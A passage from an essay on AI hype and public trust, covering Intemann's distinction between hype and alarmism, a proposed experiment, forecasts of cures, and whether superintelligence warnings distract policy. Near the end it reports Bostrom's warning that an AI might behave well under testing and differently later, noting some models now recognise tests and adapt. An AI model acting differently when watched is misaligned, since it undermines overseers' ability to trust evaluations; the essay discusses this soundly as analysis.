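Disappointment with inflated claims would explain this pattern, but so would other explanations. Gillespie's team thinks that people ran into errors and adjusted their expectations, which would be healthy if they had trusted AI too much before. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also changed what people picture when they hear "AI", so respondents may have been rating different products in the two surveys. The systems improved greatly in the two years between the surveys, so some people may have lost trust in AI while it was becoming more trustworthy.

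### Intemann on why hype wrongs its audience

Intemann argues that hype damages trust in an important sense even if nobody believes it. Science communicators aim to be accurate and understandable, to give audiences the information they need to make decisions, to arouse interest and to earn trust. In her account, communicators who hype their subject sacrifice the other goals, including trust, to arouse enthusiasm.

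An exaggeration is hype in her sense when it is inappropriate, either because it works against what the audience most needs or because the evidence is too weak given what the audience stands to lose if the claim is wrong. Going beyond the evidence is not enough, because every prediction does that. A researcher can therefore call a cancer program "promising" in a grant application, where experts will examine the details, but the same word may be hype in a leaflet for patients.

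A news story can hype a result without saying anything false. In 2016 the Washington Post reported that Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient to walk. The article explained that the study had only 18 patients and tested safety rather than effectiveness. But the headline and excited quotations made it easy for stroke patients to conclude that the treatment worked, and the emphasis on safety played down the serious adverse effects that six of the 18 patients had.

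According to one argument, trusting a speaker means relying on their honesty and goodwill as well as their competence. Someone who hypes a treatment shows that they are willing to put listeners at risk to create excitement. Even listeners who recognized the exaggeration then have good reason to distrust that person's next claim.

This argument is about whether distrust is justified, not how people will react. If a poll found that trust in AI companies had risen after a year of wild promises, Intemann could answer that people were trusting them more than they should. The argument is most convincing against careless speakers. It is less convincing against an engineer who has tested her model thoroughly and still overestimates it, because she has shown poor judgment but hardly a lack of goodwill.

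Her definition also makes hype harder to measure. Two people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether a claim is hype if they disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Comparing a claim only with its evidence avoids that dispute, but it treats an inflated claim about a chess program and one about a cancer test as equally serious.

### What an experiment would have to separate

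The surveys cannot show that exaggeration changed people's trust, because people who see a lot of AI hype also differ from others in job, age and experience with the technology. The direction of any effect is also unclear. Making Science Public's *Hype, honesty and trust* (2012) asks whether hype reduces public trust in science, or whether winning that trust increasingly depends on extravagant publicity.

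The experiments described earlier address parts of this question. Describing products in human-like language did not make people more likely to trust them overall, and students who saw a chatbot make mistakes followed it less. But human-like wording differs from an exaggerated result, and the students were reacting to a single chatbot.

Researchers could test both harms by randomly giving people either an accurate or an exaggerated news story about a program that reads X-rays. Half of each group would then read a follow-up on how the program performed in a hospital. Everyone would then read a well-supported story about a different AI system, say how much they believed it, and have the chance to open the underlying study. If exaggeration creates too much trust, people who read the exaggerated story without the follow-up should overestimate the X-ray program. If disappointment spreads to other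 AI systems, those who also read the follow-up should be less willing to believe the second story. Recording who opens the study would show whether a change in belief also changes how often people check the evidence.

### Promises of cures

Scientists can often judge the boldest promises about AI better than the public can. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In 2025, Demis Hassabis said on American television that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Both men hedged, and Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, but a patient who hears "the end of disease" may not remember the conditions.

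The headline of The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* suggests a broad loss of faith, but the article opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies how AI can improve healthcare and considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis. Someone who admires the technology can still doubt a timetable, and the headline doesn't show how many scientists do.

One practical reason to doubt the timetables is that drugs have to be tested on people. AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to wait, sometimes for years, to see whether patients who take it live longer. Even so, AI's contribution to biology should not be dismissed. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

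### Do dramatic forecasts distract from present harms?

Some critics object to dramatic forecasts even when listeners trust the forecaster, because they think such forecasts direct governments towards the wrong problems. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that talk of superintelligence takes attention and money away from problems such as privacy and discrimination. He also feared that it would be used to justify costly rules and would move decisions into security meetings without civil rights groups.

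O'Shaughnessy's best evidence came from Washington in 2023. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which left out the products companies were already selling. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the licensing he proposed was not meant for existing models. Members of both parties praised his candour, although O'Shaughnessy says Altman avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. If that account is right, a frightening forecast can increase politicians' trust in the person who makes it.

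In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, Coyne (2026), a public policy student at the University of Michigan, extends the objection to hopeful forecasts. Coyne argues that predictions of a cure for cancer, like predictions of extinction, hide smaller problems that already affect people, such as errors and discrimination in hiring, lending and child welfare.

Both critics underestimated the technology. O'Shaughnessy wrote that nothing guaranteed further gains from more data and computing power, and Coyne placed AI near the peak of a cycle of inflated expectations only months before the mathematical proofs of 2026. But their argument about attention does not depend on AI being weak, because a government can neglect discrimination in hiring no matter how good the models become.

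This argument depends on the two concerns competing. O'Shaughnessy admits that governments could in theory deal with both, but argues that they have too little time and political capital. Ordinary people don't seem to feel they must choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Legislators can't prioritize everything as easily as poll respondents can, so a better test would compare how much committee time and money went to present harms before and after warnings about superintelligence became common.

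People who warn about advanced AI reply that they mean what they say. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That is hard to explain as marketing, though a sincere warning can still be wrong. The motives of company leaders are harder to judge. Ortutay and Sanders report that some of them are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown would reduce their companies' sales, but it could also protect them from competitors.

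Some past warnings have proved at least partly accurate. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, warning that people could use such models to produce misleading news and spam. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. The warning was premature for GPT-2, since OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model that November. By 2024, however, OpenAI was banning accounts that used its far stronger models for covert propaganda.

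In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while people were testing it and differently later. Some models can now recognise tests and adapt to them. Bostrom also feared that such a system would then seize power, which has not happened. Two examples can't establish how often such warnings come true, but they show that people were wrong to dismiss the warnings as hype.

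Intemann's account helps explain when an early warning is justified. She reserves "hype" for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism". In one of her cases, the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered in 1998 that BPA, a chemical in many plastics, was damaging the eggs of her laboratory mice. Hunt warned the public with evidence only from mice, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning could be reasonable because BPA was in baby bottles, and failing to warn about a real danger might have harmed many children.

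The same reasoning can be expressed in numbers. If a danger has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and a precaution that costs *C* would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough. This supports preparing for dangerous AI before anyone can prove it is coming. O'Shaughnessy could reply that the cost is larger than it looks, since licences for training advanced models would burden small companies and open-source developers.

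Wanting precautions against an unlikely danger does not justify describing it as likely. Someone who believes the chance of a disaster is 5% can say so and still urge the government to prepare. If the disaster never comes, her listeners will have no reason to think she misled them, and they may still listen to her next warning.
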